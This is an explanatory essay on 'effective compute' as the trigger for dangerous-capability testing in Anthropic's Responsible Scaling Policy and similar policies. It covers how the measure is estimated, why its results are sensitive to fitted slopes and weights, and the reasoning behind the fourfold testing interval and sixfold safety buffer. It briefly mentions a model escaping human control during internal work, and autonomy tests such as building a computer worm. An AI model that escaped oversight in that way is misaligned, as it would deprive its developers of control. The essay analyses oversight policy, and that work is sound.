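# Effective-compute triggers in frontier developers' safety policies, and what they show about effective compute as a legal standard

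## What effective compute is and why Anthropic tied safety tests to it

Effective compute is a measure of the computation used to train an AI model, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. Two developers may use the same amount of computation and end up with models of different quality because one had a better method. Effective compute is meant to capture that difference, which a plain count of computation misses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the measure from September 2023 to February 2026 to decide when it had to test a model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar rules. All of these rules were voluntary, but they are relevant to legislation because legislators who want to regulate the most capable models need some way to identify them.

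### Training compute and what it buys

A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, traditionally the largest stage of training, a computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A model's raw training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

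Researchers usually score the trained model by its cross-entropy loss on text it has not seen. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the words that actually followed. As training compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by a roughly constant proportion, provided that the developer divides the extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit a curve to their scores and predict fairly well how a much larger one will score. There is no settled explanation for this pattern, but one common intuition is that a model learns the frequent patterns of language first and needs more and more parameters and examples to learn the rare ones, so returns diminish steadily. The pattern also holds only for the average score. A particular ability, such as planning a laboratory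 procedure, may appear early, late or quite suddenly, and developers cannot predict when from the loss curve.

Each such curve describes one way of training. A better method shifts the whole curve, so the developer reaches the same score with fewer FLOP, largely because less of the computation is wasted. A garbled or duplicated web page takes as much computation to process as a page of a good textbook but improves the model less. Better network designs and better procedures for adjusting the parameters save computation in a similar way. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic put efficiency gains for language models at about 2.8-fold a year, citing the research group Epoch AI. It put the growth in raw compute for the most advanced models at 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and May 2024.

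Effective compute combines growth in raw compute with growth in the efficiency of training methods. It is the training compute that a fixed baseline method would need to match a model's measured performance. Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ FLOP to train its last model and uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ for the next, with methods 2.8 times as efficient. The old methods would have needed 2.8 times as much compute to match the new model, or 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore risen 4.2-fold, although raw compute has risen by only half. If methods become about 2.8 times as efficient in a year, a developer that only kept pace with the field's methods could pass a fourfold increase in effective compute within a year by using 50% more raw compute.

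Effective compute is a hypothetical quantity. Nobody runs the larger training job, so the developer has to infer the figure from the model's scores. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples). It proposed to track the figure through measures such as loss on a test set. Version 2.2 defined a K-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K would produce. Both definitions express performance in units of computation.

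A case at Anthropic illustrates why the adjustment matters. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes a November 2026 review by the Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its researchers guessed that AI was speeding up the research. The doubling may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's own team disagreed on some points. Still, if METR is right, someone who tracked only the FLOP count would have missed the acceleration.

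### Why a safety policy needed a testing schedule

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, which originally meant the risk of an AI model directly causing harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2026) still describes the policy as a voluntary framework. The first version ranked models by AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, or would show a low level of autonomous ability. Higher levels required stricter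 safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

That promise made the timing of tests important. Anthropic distinguished the risks of releasing a model from the risks of possessing one. Thieves might steal a model's parameters and use them, or the model might escape human control during internal work. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent either. Anthropic therefore committed to having the level 3 security measures in place before it trained a level 3 model, so it had to find out during training how close a model was to level 3.

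Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much further scaling would produce a significant risk, though its work on Claude 2 suggested a real chance that the next generation of models would pose one. It also could not test all the time, because serious tests for dangerous abilities are slow, partly because testers must first bring out the most that a model can do. A commercial model may refuse to discuss pathogens, and the refusal can hide what it can do. A half-trained model has not yet gone through the later stages that make it usable, so testers have to do some fine-tuning themselves. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish the full set of tests and the decision that followed within about a month.

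Because training can continue between rounds of tests, a model that passes one round may exceed the dangerous level by the next. Anthropic said its testing schedule was meant to limit this risk of overshoot. It combined a regular testing interval with a safety buffer, so that the tests would give a warning somewhat below the level of real concern.

Anthropic did not explain at length why it used effective compute to set the interval between tests, but its reasons are fairly easy to infer. Months are easy to count, but a developer may multiply its compute several times over in one quarter and add little in the next. Raw FLOP counts measure the size of a training run but miss improvements in method. Anthropic had defined "scaling" to include both more compute and better algorithms, so its policy on responsible scaling needed a unit that reflected both. Effective compute could also be checked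 quickly, since the loss is available during training and automated tests take little staff time, and Anthropic could use these checks to tell when the slower, more expensive tests were due. The measure was less suited to improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting or tools, so Anthropic added a time-based testing interval for those.

Reaching the trigger required Anthropic to test whether a model was dangerous, and only a worrying result led to stronger safeguards or a pause. Under version 2.2, a model that had reached neither the fourfold mark nor the calendar limit needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, chose to order it. An underestimate of effective compute could therefore be worse than an overestimate, because it might leave a dangerous model unexamined until the calendar limit was reached, rather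 than just cause an unnecessary round of tests.

Anthropic publishes the versions of its policy with their effective dates. They fall into three groups by how they word the trigger. The last row follows version 3.4 (July 2026) because Anthropic revised the rule on individual models in May 2026.

| Versions | In force from | What called for an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Every fourfold jump in effective compute, including during training, and every three months |
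| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 (2.2: May 2025) | A fourfold or greater rise in effective compute since the last full assessment, or six months of accumulated post-training gains |
| 3.0 onward | February 2026 | No stated ratio: a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a "significantly more capable" public release or a riskier internal model |

### Trigger, capability threshold and scope rule

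Anthropic used effective compute mainly for a modest purpose, scheduling tests. The trigger compares a model with the last one the same company tested, so the company doesn't have to decide how much effective compute is dangerous. A moderate error in measuring effective compute makes a test happen earlier or later, and the buffer is meant to absorb some of the delay.

Effective compute needs to be a more reliable measure when it defines a capability threshold, because crossing the threshold requires stronger safeguards and not only tests. Anthropic used it to define one such threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the company would treat the threshold as crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose, or looked set to rise, by two years' worth of normal progress in a single year. Anthropic put normal progress at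 about 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2-fold growth in raw compute, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency and an estimated threefold gain from post-training. Two years of that progress is 35², or roughly a thousandfold. Reaching that pace would have required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic itself described the post-training estimate as informal, and squaring the product magnifies any error in it. If the true post-training gain were twofold, the same calculation would give about 550-fold.

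Anthropic has since changed the threshold. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test is whether AI capabilities in aggregate are improving at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. The policy uses effective compute only to illustrate this rate. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring something like 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Although the company had the best access to the data, it relied partly on a forecast, basing its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not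 meet the threshold by itself.

Legislators could also use effective compute to decide which models or developers a law covers. Statutes that sort models by training computation, such as the EU's AI Act, count raw FLOP. Anthropic's trigger is a less useful template for such a rule than it may seem, because the rule has to work across companies. A threshold of "four times the last model we tested" can't determine whether a new company falls under the law. Legislators would need a fixed quantity and a common baseline, since two companies using different baselines could correctly report different figures for equally capable models. Errors would also have different consequences, because a disputed measurement would decide whether a company had legal duties, possibly backed by penalties, and the company would have good reason to contest it.

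### From a company's rule to a state's

In the introduction to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic offered the policy as a prototype for other developers and as possible guidance for regulators. If a company can apply such a rule to itself, does that show that a government could impose one?

Some of what made the rule workable for Anthropic would not carry over to a statute. The company had its own training records, chose its own baseline and picked the tests. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decided what it meant. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric with another in a similar spirit. That flexibility is sensible in an internal procedure for a new and uncertain quantity, but in a statute it would let the regulated company control how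 its effective compute is measured.

METR's review gives some reason to think that outsiders could do part of the job. Using about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, its researchers ruled out growth in compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. An effective-compute rule depends on this kind of separation. But Anthropic had invited METR, and it redacted much of what METR found. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them because details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. A regulator checking a claim about the efficiency of a company's methods would probably need similar details from companies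 that had not volunteered for review.

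## How effective compute is measured

A developer can calculate effective compute from test scores in a few lines of arithmetic. The result is very sensitive to the slope of the curve the developer fits to its smaller models, and Anthropic's policy left that slope and several other choices to the company.

### From a test score to a multiple of compute

The developer starts with a baseline: one network design, one training procedure and one collection of training text. It trains a handful of models this way, each with more compute than the last, and measures their loss on the same unseen text. Some of that loss will never go away. Even a perfect model could not predict every next word, because most sentences can continue in several sensible ways. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of how quickly training methods improve, follows the usual practice of treating this irreducible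 loss as a fixed property of the dataset. The remainder, called reducible loss, shrinks as the developer adds compute. If R is the reducible loss and C is training compute, the curve usually looks like this:

R = k · C^(−a)

Here k is a constant and a is the slope, which describes how quickly extra compute brings the loss down.

The developer then runs the new model on the same text, subtracts the irreducible loss and solves the formula for the compute that the baseline method would have needed to do equally well. Dividing this by the compute of the earlier baseline model gives the rise in effective compute, K. The constant k cancels out:

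K = (R_base / R_new)^(1/a)

The formula does not include the new model's own FLOP count, so two models with the same score have the same effective compute, whether the score came from a bigger training run or a better method. The developer divides K by the growth in raw compute to find how much of the rise came from efficiency.

Because a is small, 1/a is large, so small differences in loss become large differences in compute. Suppose a new model has 6.7% less reducible loss than the last model the developer tested, which belongs to the baseline family. If a is 0.05, effective compute has risen 4.0-fold, which meets a fourfold trigger. If a is 0.06, the rise is about 3.2-fold and the trigger is not met. If a is 0.04, the rise is about 5.7-fold. The models and their scores are the same in all three cases, so whether the developer has to run its tests depends only on the fitted slope.

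Published slopes differ by more than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a slope of 0.093 for small transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It cites one study with slopes between 0.092 and 0.106 and another with a slope of 0.154, which used different text and split it into units differently. A 6.7% improvement would mean a 2.1-fold rise on a slope of 0.093 and a 1.6-fold rise on a slope of 0.154. Each slope may be correct for its own data, but a developer can't use one measured in someone else's experiment.

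The developer also has to estimate the irreducible loss, since nobody can observe it directly. If the baseline model's total loss is 2.20 and the new model's is 2.18, an irreducible loss of 1.9 and a slope of 0.05 imply that effective compute has risen about fourfold. With an irreducible loss of 1.8 and the same slope, it has risen only 2.8-fold. A careful developer would refit the slope after changing the irreducible loss, which brings the second estimate back to about 3.9-fold. Refitting removes most of the error over such a short extrapolation but helps less over a long one. At the loss where the 1.9 curve gives a thousandfold rise, the refitted 1.8 curve gives about 730-fold.

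### What Anthropic's two definitions left open

Anthropic first proposed measuring effective compute by loss on a test set. By version 2.2 of its policy, the company planned instead to use a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, for measurements during pretraining. It had also removed fine-tuning from the definition of effective compute.

The newer definition is closer to the risks the policy was written to address. Loss on ordinary text averages over all kinds of writing, including recipes and football reports, so a model could become much better at chemistry without changing that average very much. But a mix of datasets has to be weighted, and the weights can determine whether a model reaches the trigger. Suppose a new model's effective compute has risen sixfold on coding and 2.5-fold on science. A geometric average with equal weights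 gives a 3.9-fold increase, just below the fourfold trigger. Putting 60% of the weight on coding gives 4.2-fold, which is above it. Neither definition specifies the baseline, the test data, the weights or the curve, and someone outside the company would need all of them to reproduce the figure.

Weights matter because developers specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models across 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Ho and his colleagues also note that weights can arise by accident. Under their method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles the influence of its subject matter, although the questions haven't changed.

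The choice of test data can even determine whether measured effective compute rises or falls. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on publicly available text collections from different years. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on an older collection of web pages. The test was mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and Patel and Han suspect that much of the Pile's specialised material helped little with these. A developer that used a similar test for a safety trigger could add a large amount of biology and code to its training data and record a fall in effective compute. This is a good argument for Anthropic's move towards coding and science data, even though the move made the measure harder to check.

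Effective compute is also hard to measure during pretraining. Developers commonly make smaller parameter adjustments towards the end of training, and the loss then drops further. A half-trained model can therefore look worse than a smaller model that has finished training with the same amount of compute. A developer that compares the half-trained model with finished ones will underestimate the model's effective compute and may test it too late. Anthropic acknowledged in version 1.0 of its policy that performance may not scale linearly with compute partway through training, and it relied on its safety buffer to cover some of this risk.

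Version 2.2 also used effective compute for a decision that needed more precision than the fourfold rule. If a model required stronger security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would not train another model with comparable or greater capabilities, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". With a slope of 0.05, a 1% error in reducible loss changes the effective-compute estimate by about a fifth. That error is tolerable for deciding whether to start a round of tests around the fourfold mark, but it could determine whether a company has to stop a training run when two models are almost equal.

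### Estimates from outside the companies

Researchers outside the large developers have mostly tried to estimate how quickly training methods improve across the whole field. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third of what it was a year earlier, they count that as a threefold gain in efficiency.

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability number for each model. They assumed that this number rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and they estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared the same training recipe. Efficiency rises about fourfold a year with the slope from Llama 2 (95% confidence interval one to ten), twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1 (seven to fifty), and about sixfold with the average slope. The Llama 3.1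 estimate is higher because those models gained less from extra compute, so more of the field's progress is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to discard it.

The same uncertainty can affect a comparison between two specific models. On the same capability scale, Claude 2.0 scores 1.40 and Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67. The gap implies a 3.9-fold rise in effective compute on the Llama 2 slope, 5.0-fold on the average slope and 9.5-fold on the Llama 3.1 slope. These figures don't indicate what Anthropic found, because it could fit a slope to its own models and had proposed a different kind of test. Still, whether this pair would meet the trigger depends on which family of open models supplies the slope.

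The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. One way of combining the lines gives a gain of about 60-fold a year, and another gives 16-fold. The paper's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two-fold to 200-fold.

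The separate lines give very different results. In the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the gain is about 30,000-fold a year for models that score at least 45 on the index and about twofold for those that score at least 50, though the second line covers only five weeks of releases. A commenter argued that this spread showed that the method was unreliable and blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author reran the analysis without them, the higher overall estimate fell only to 44-fold and the lower one stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim about those two models but still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, partly because developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. The author and the commenter ended up with fairly similar forecasts for the next year, which suggests that catch-up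 gains well above threefold are plausible, though the exact number is unreliable.

Matching an existing model is also easier than advancing the frontier. Once someone has built a capable model, others can train smaller ones on its output, a technique called distillation. The MIRI analysis distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier, and describes effective compute at the frontier as "not easily measured". Anthropic's trigger was aimed at its own most capable models, so the 16-fold and 60-fold figures probably overstate how quickly better methods alone would have set it off.

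The table compares the main estimates. The last column converts each one into the time a developer would take to reach a fourfold rise in effective compute without increasing its raw compute.

| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Reported range | Time to a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of language models from 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, later recalculation) | 15 months |
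| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, slopes from three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across the families | 9 months |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to reach each benchmark level | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around a forecast of 20) | 6 or 4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training experiments, extended to 2023 compute levels | 2.1-fold | No interval for the annual rate | 22 months |
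| Patel and Han | Small training experiments with methods and data from 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) | 37 months |

The studies cover different periods and kinds of progress, so they don't all contradict one another. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed most of the field and found error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which includes gains after pretraining, was around tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He also reports a serious criticism of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which he co-wrote. The study assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. According to the economist Parker Whitfill, dropping that assumption could make its estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

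Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that required compute halves every six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it falls about fourfold a year.

A developer applying a fourfold rule has an easier job than these researchers. It needs two scores and a slope, but not an estimate of how fast the field is moving. It also doesn't need to separate the effects of its better methods from those of its larger training runs, because the trigger counts both. Much of the uncertainty in the table comes from guessing other companies' compute or comparing models years apart, and neither problem arises when a company compares two of its own recent models. Estimating the slope is still a problem,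 as is the possibility that a method's advantage changes with the size of the training run.

### When the gain depends on scale

The first section's example multiplied the growth in raw compute by the gain in efficiency. This works only if the better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, in which case the old and new methods would form parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If the new method's line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the training run, and a gain measured on small models will understate the gain for a large one.

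Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training transformers alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5. They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and found that loss fell with added compute at almost the same rate in both. When they extrapolated their results to 2023 compute levels, the methods they examined accounted for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. The switch to transformers and a better division of compute between larger models and more text made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

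Researchers had already noticed a similar problem in image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because old methods can reach it with moderately more compute. A hard target makes the new methods look responsible for nearly all the progress, because the old ones might need enormously more compute to reach it.

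Scale dependence also makes the choice of baseline more important. Gundlach and his colleagues consider increasingly large models that share a modern design, a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network is active for each word. Compared with an LSTM, the efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays at twofold. If raw compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, as they assume, a developer that tripled its raw compute and changed nothing else would record roughly a 4.4-fold rise in effective compute against the LSTM and a threefold rise against the transformer. No developer would choose an LSTM as its baseline today, but a company that kept the same baseline for many years might gradually run into a milder version of this problem, and one that kept updating its baseline would lose a consistent series of measurements.

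The evidence for scale dependence is good but not conclusive. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Ho, writing about an earlier version of the study for Epoch AI, objected that it extrapolated its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had used a much larger collection of real models and found the opposite, that changes in slope had contributed very little. Direct experiments seem more convincing, because newer methods in the historical data almost always come with larger training runs, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress so far has favoured large scales, which is too confident given how far the LSTM results have to be extrapolated.

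For a safety trigger, a developer should score the new model itself. Measuring each improvement on small models and multiplying the gains may miss gains that appear only at full size, and it may count overlapping gains twice. When Gundlach and his colleagues combined all the changes they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold. Scoring the full-size model avoids the double counting, and the remaining error comes from extending the baseline curve.

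### Whether developers can do better with their own data

A developer could reasonably reply that the wide ranges in the table reflect what outsiders don't know. It has exact records of its own compute, and it can train as many baseline models as it can afford, repeat the runs to average out random variation and give every model the same test. Ho and his colleagues had only three suitable families of models.

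Patel and Han had the same kind of control on a small scale, so their results are a useful check on this argument. They trained models with methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, at several compute budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and repeated the main runs from different random starting points. They estimated an annual gain of 1.57-fold, with a standard error of about 5%. At that precision, a developer could easily tell a threefold rise from a fivefold one, so controlled experiments remove much of the uncertainty.

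However, the interval covers only the uncertainty within one experimental design. Patel and Han expected the real uncertainty in their comparison of training methods to be larger because they had done little tuning of training settings such as the learning rate. They also thought a test of coding or problem-solving would have produced very different numbers. One of their training recipes, NeoX, had a lower loss on held-out text than the older GPT-2 recipe but did worse on the benchmark at their largest budget. Noise in the benchmark may explain this. Even so, two developers would have disagreed about which recipe was better if one had used loss and the other the benchmark.

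Their results also raise a problem for the measure Anthropic originally proposed. Patel and Han decided they could not compare their models by loss on a fixed test set, because the models had learned from different text. A model whose training data resembles the test will predict it better without necessarily being more capable. Commercial developers change their data too, and better data accounted for most of the improvement in this experiment. At the largest budget, it brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the six years, while better training methods brought a 3.7-fold gain. Loss on a fixed test is therefore least reliable for measuring the effect of better data, which may be the largest source of progress. Benchmark scores partly avoid this problem, but they are noisier, and developers can train towards them.

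Distillation, or training a model on the output of a larger one, complicates any version of the measure because the new model can score well with very little compute of its own. According to Ho's Epoch AI article, the concept of effective compute partly fails here, since the saving depends on the larger model already existing and doesn't help the developer reach higher capabilities with its largest training run. Anthropic's formula would still give the distilled model a high figure. That is probably right for a safety trigger, because a small model that matches a dangerous large one is also dangerous, but the figure isn't evidence that the company could now train much stronger models.

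A developer with more money and better records can still get the slope wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published one of the founding papers on how loss falls with compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite later research that found the paper had misestimated some of the exponents, partly because it used small models and left some parameters out of the count. The error was hard to see at the scales tested and grew at larger ones. Developers now have much more experience, but each new flagship model is still likely to use more compute than most of the runs used to fit the curve.

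A company can limit these problems by choosing the test, weights and type of curve before it trains the new model, and keeping them for the next one. It would then have a fairly consistent record of its own progress, and could probably tell a twofold rise in effective compute from a tenfold one. Results close to fourfold would still depend on those choices, and another company could make different but equally reasonable ones unless a law gave both the same baseline.

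## Why fourfold: the testing interval and the safety buffer

Anthropic chose a fourfold testing interval to fit within a sixfold safety buffer. In version 1.0 of its policy, it aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model was still about sixfold below the dangerous level in effective compute. It tested after every fourfold rise so that a model could not go from just under the warning level to the dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 but kept the interval, which left it with a weaker argument for choosing four over any other number.

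### How the two numbers fitted together

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should start to show warning signs at D/6. In the worst case, the testers examine a model just under D/6, find no warning signs and let training continue. The next test is due after a fourfold rise, at 4 × D/6, or two thirds of D. Effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before it reaches D. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during testing.

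If the testers found warning signs and the level 3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. It expected to end up with a model that "just barely" showed the warning signs, although by its own calculation the model could be almost fourfold above the warning level when the test began.

The time a factor of 1.5 allows depends on the training run. Methods mostly stay the same within a run, so effective compute grows roughly in line with the FLOP spent, and the testers have half as long as the run has already taken. If the model reaches the fourfold mark on day 60, they have about 30 days. A company with three times as many chips would reach the same mark on day 20 and leave its testers ten days. Anthropic later set itself a target of about a month for the full tests and the decision, so on a fast run it might have had to pause training until the results were ready.

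With a k-fold testing interval and a b-fold safety buffer, a model that has just avoided a warning can reach k/b of the dangerous level before its next test. The table keeps the buffer at sixfold and varies the interval. The last column assumes that effective compute grows about 11.8-fold a year, the product of the growth rates for raw compute and efficiency in Anthropic's policy.

| Interval | Highest level before the next test | Room left for training during the test | Rounds of tests over a hundredfold rise | Time between rounds |
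|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | One third of D | 3-fold | 6 | 3.4 months |
| Fourfold | Two thirds of D | 1.5-fold | 3 | 6.7 months |
| Sixfold | D | None | 2 | 8.7 months |

A sixfold testing interval would have left no margin within a sixfold buffer. A twofold interval would have been safer but would have needed twice as many rounds of tests as a fourfold one. Four is a reasonable compromise, but three would also have worked, and Anthropic published no calculation to justify choosing four over other values. It suggested that models at higher safety levels might need a test after every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for the pace of improvements in post-training and elicitation. OpenAI later chose a twofold interval and Google DeepMind a sixfold one.

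### Placing the warning level

The arithmetic assumes that the warning comes at one sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. If the true buffer is threefold, a model that has just avoided a warning can reach four thirds of the dangerous level before its next test. To place the warning correctly, Anthropic needed to know how much effective compute would produce an ability that no model had yet shown.

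An error in measuring effective compute also reduces the margin. If the fitted slope is off by as much as in the earlier example, so that a measured fourfold rise is really about 5.7-fold, the room left for training during the test shrinks from 1.5-fold to 1.06-fold, even if the buffer is exactly right.

After a warning, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the model. If the buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to the next level, the tests had been too cautious, and Anthropic would write new ones, update the policy and resume training. Anthropic was more likely to discover the opposite error too late. If a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, staff would lock down access to its parameters, senior executives would consider deleting them, and Anthropic would revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often.

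Anthropic's tests for autonomous ability show how loosely the buffer was tied to test scores. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as building a simple computer worm, and wanted each to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the warning mark if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic called the 50% mark conservative and said this mark implemented the buffer, but did not explain why 50% corresponded to a sixfold gap.

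Elsewhere in version 1.0, Anthropic used the same 50% mark to define level 3. The mark cannot be both the dangerous level and a warning sixfold below it. In the forum post *My reading of Anthropic’s ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted* (ARA stands for autonomous replication and adaptation), an outside reader thought the literal text made the mark the definition of level 3, but assumed that Anthropic meant it as the warning. That assumption is probably right, since Anthropic explicitly linked the mark to the buffer. In a statute, the same ambiguity would leave a company and its regulator disagreeing, by a factor of six in effective compute, about when the company had to act.

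### Whether dangerous abilities rise smoothly

A buffer measured in effective compute also relies on dangerous abilities growing steadily as effective compute rises. Steady improvement on small steps can still produce a sudden jump on whole tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes the task about 0.5% of the time, and one that gets 95% right completes it 7.7% of the time. Under Anthropic's ten-try rule, the share of such tasks the model passes would rise from about 5% to 55%, which is above the warning mark. If a fourfold rise in effective compute halves the error rate, this entire jump happens between one test and the next.

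The generous pass rule does help. A model that passes 55% of these tasks still fails more than nine attempts in ten, so the warning comes before the model is reliable, but it is much harder to tell how long before. If every fourfold rise in effective compute halves the error rate, a further sixfold rise takes success on a single attempt from 7.7% to about 36%. If halving the error rate takes a tenfold rise, success reaches only about 23%. Anthropic would have needed to know how quickly the error rate falls as effective compute rises, and to decide what success rate was dangerous, before it could say that a 50% pass mark gave a sixfold buffer.

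Anthropic has made mixed statements about whether capabilities improve smoothly with scale. Its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that each new generation of models had "emergent capabilities", which made the next generation unusually hard to anticipate. The same post said that smooth scaling laws for dangerous abilities would be ideal, because Anthropic could then predict when those abilities might appear. Five months later, Anthropic wrote that capability improvements currently "happen more smoothly with scale", and argued that doing without a precise buffer therefore posed little risk for the time being. It gave no measurements for either claim. Both could be true, since average scores can rise steadily while particular abilities appear suddenly.

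In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its capability thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. This suggests that Anthropic was no closer to placing a warning a known distance below a threshold, since it was struggling to tell which side of the threshold a model was on. It isn't direct evidence that abilities jump suddenly, because an ability could rise smoothly and still be hard to measure.

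### Testing a half-trained model

If a new model will have ten times the effective compute of the last one tested, it passes the fourfold mark about 40% of the way through training and the sixfold mark at about 60%. A test of the finished model could come well after the point where Anthropic should have paused, so version 1.0 also applied the fourfold rule during training. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic said that it tested models partway through training if they reached the fourfold mark.

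A partly trained model is difficult to test fairly because it has not had all of its fine-tuning. Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning before each test and expected to adjust its methods with experience, for example by changing the difficulty of the tasks to allow for the model's limitations. At high safety levels, it might carry out the full fine-tuning even partway through training. This would give a more accurate result but take longer, and continued training could use up the 1.5-fold margin in the meantime.

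The errors in these tests tend to make the developer underestimate the model. The developer is likely to underestimate a half-trained model's effective compute and so test it late, and the missing fine-tuning then makes the model look less capable in the test. If the true effective compute is 1.5 times the measured figure, a test due at fourfold takes place at sixfold, which uses up the whole safety buffer before testing begins.

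*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a review of the first policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged the policy's monitoring during training "decently strong". It also warned that tests show only the abilities testers manage to bring out, citing research in which a model gave better answers when promised a $300,000 tip. A buffer has to cover this kind of underestimate as well as growth between tests.

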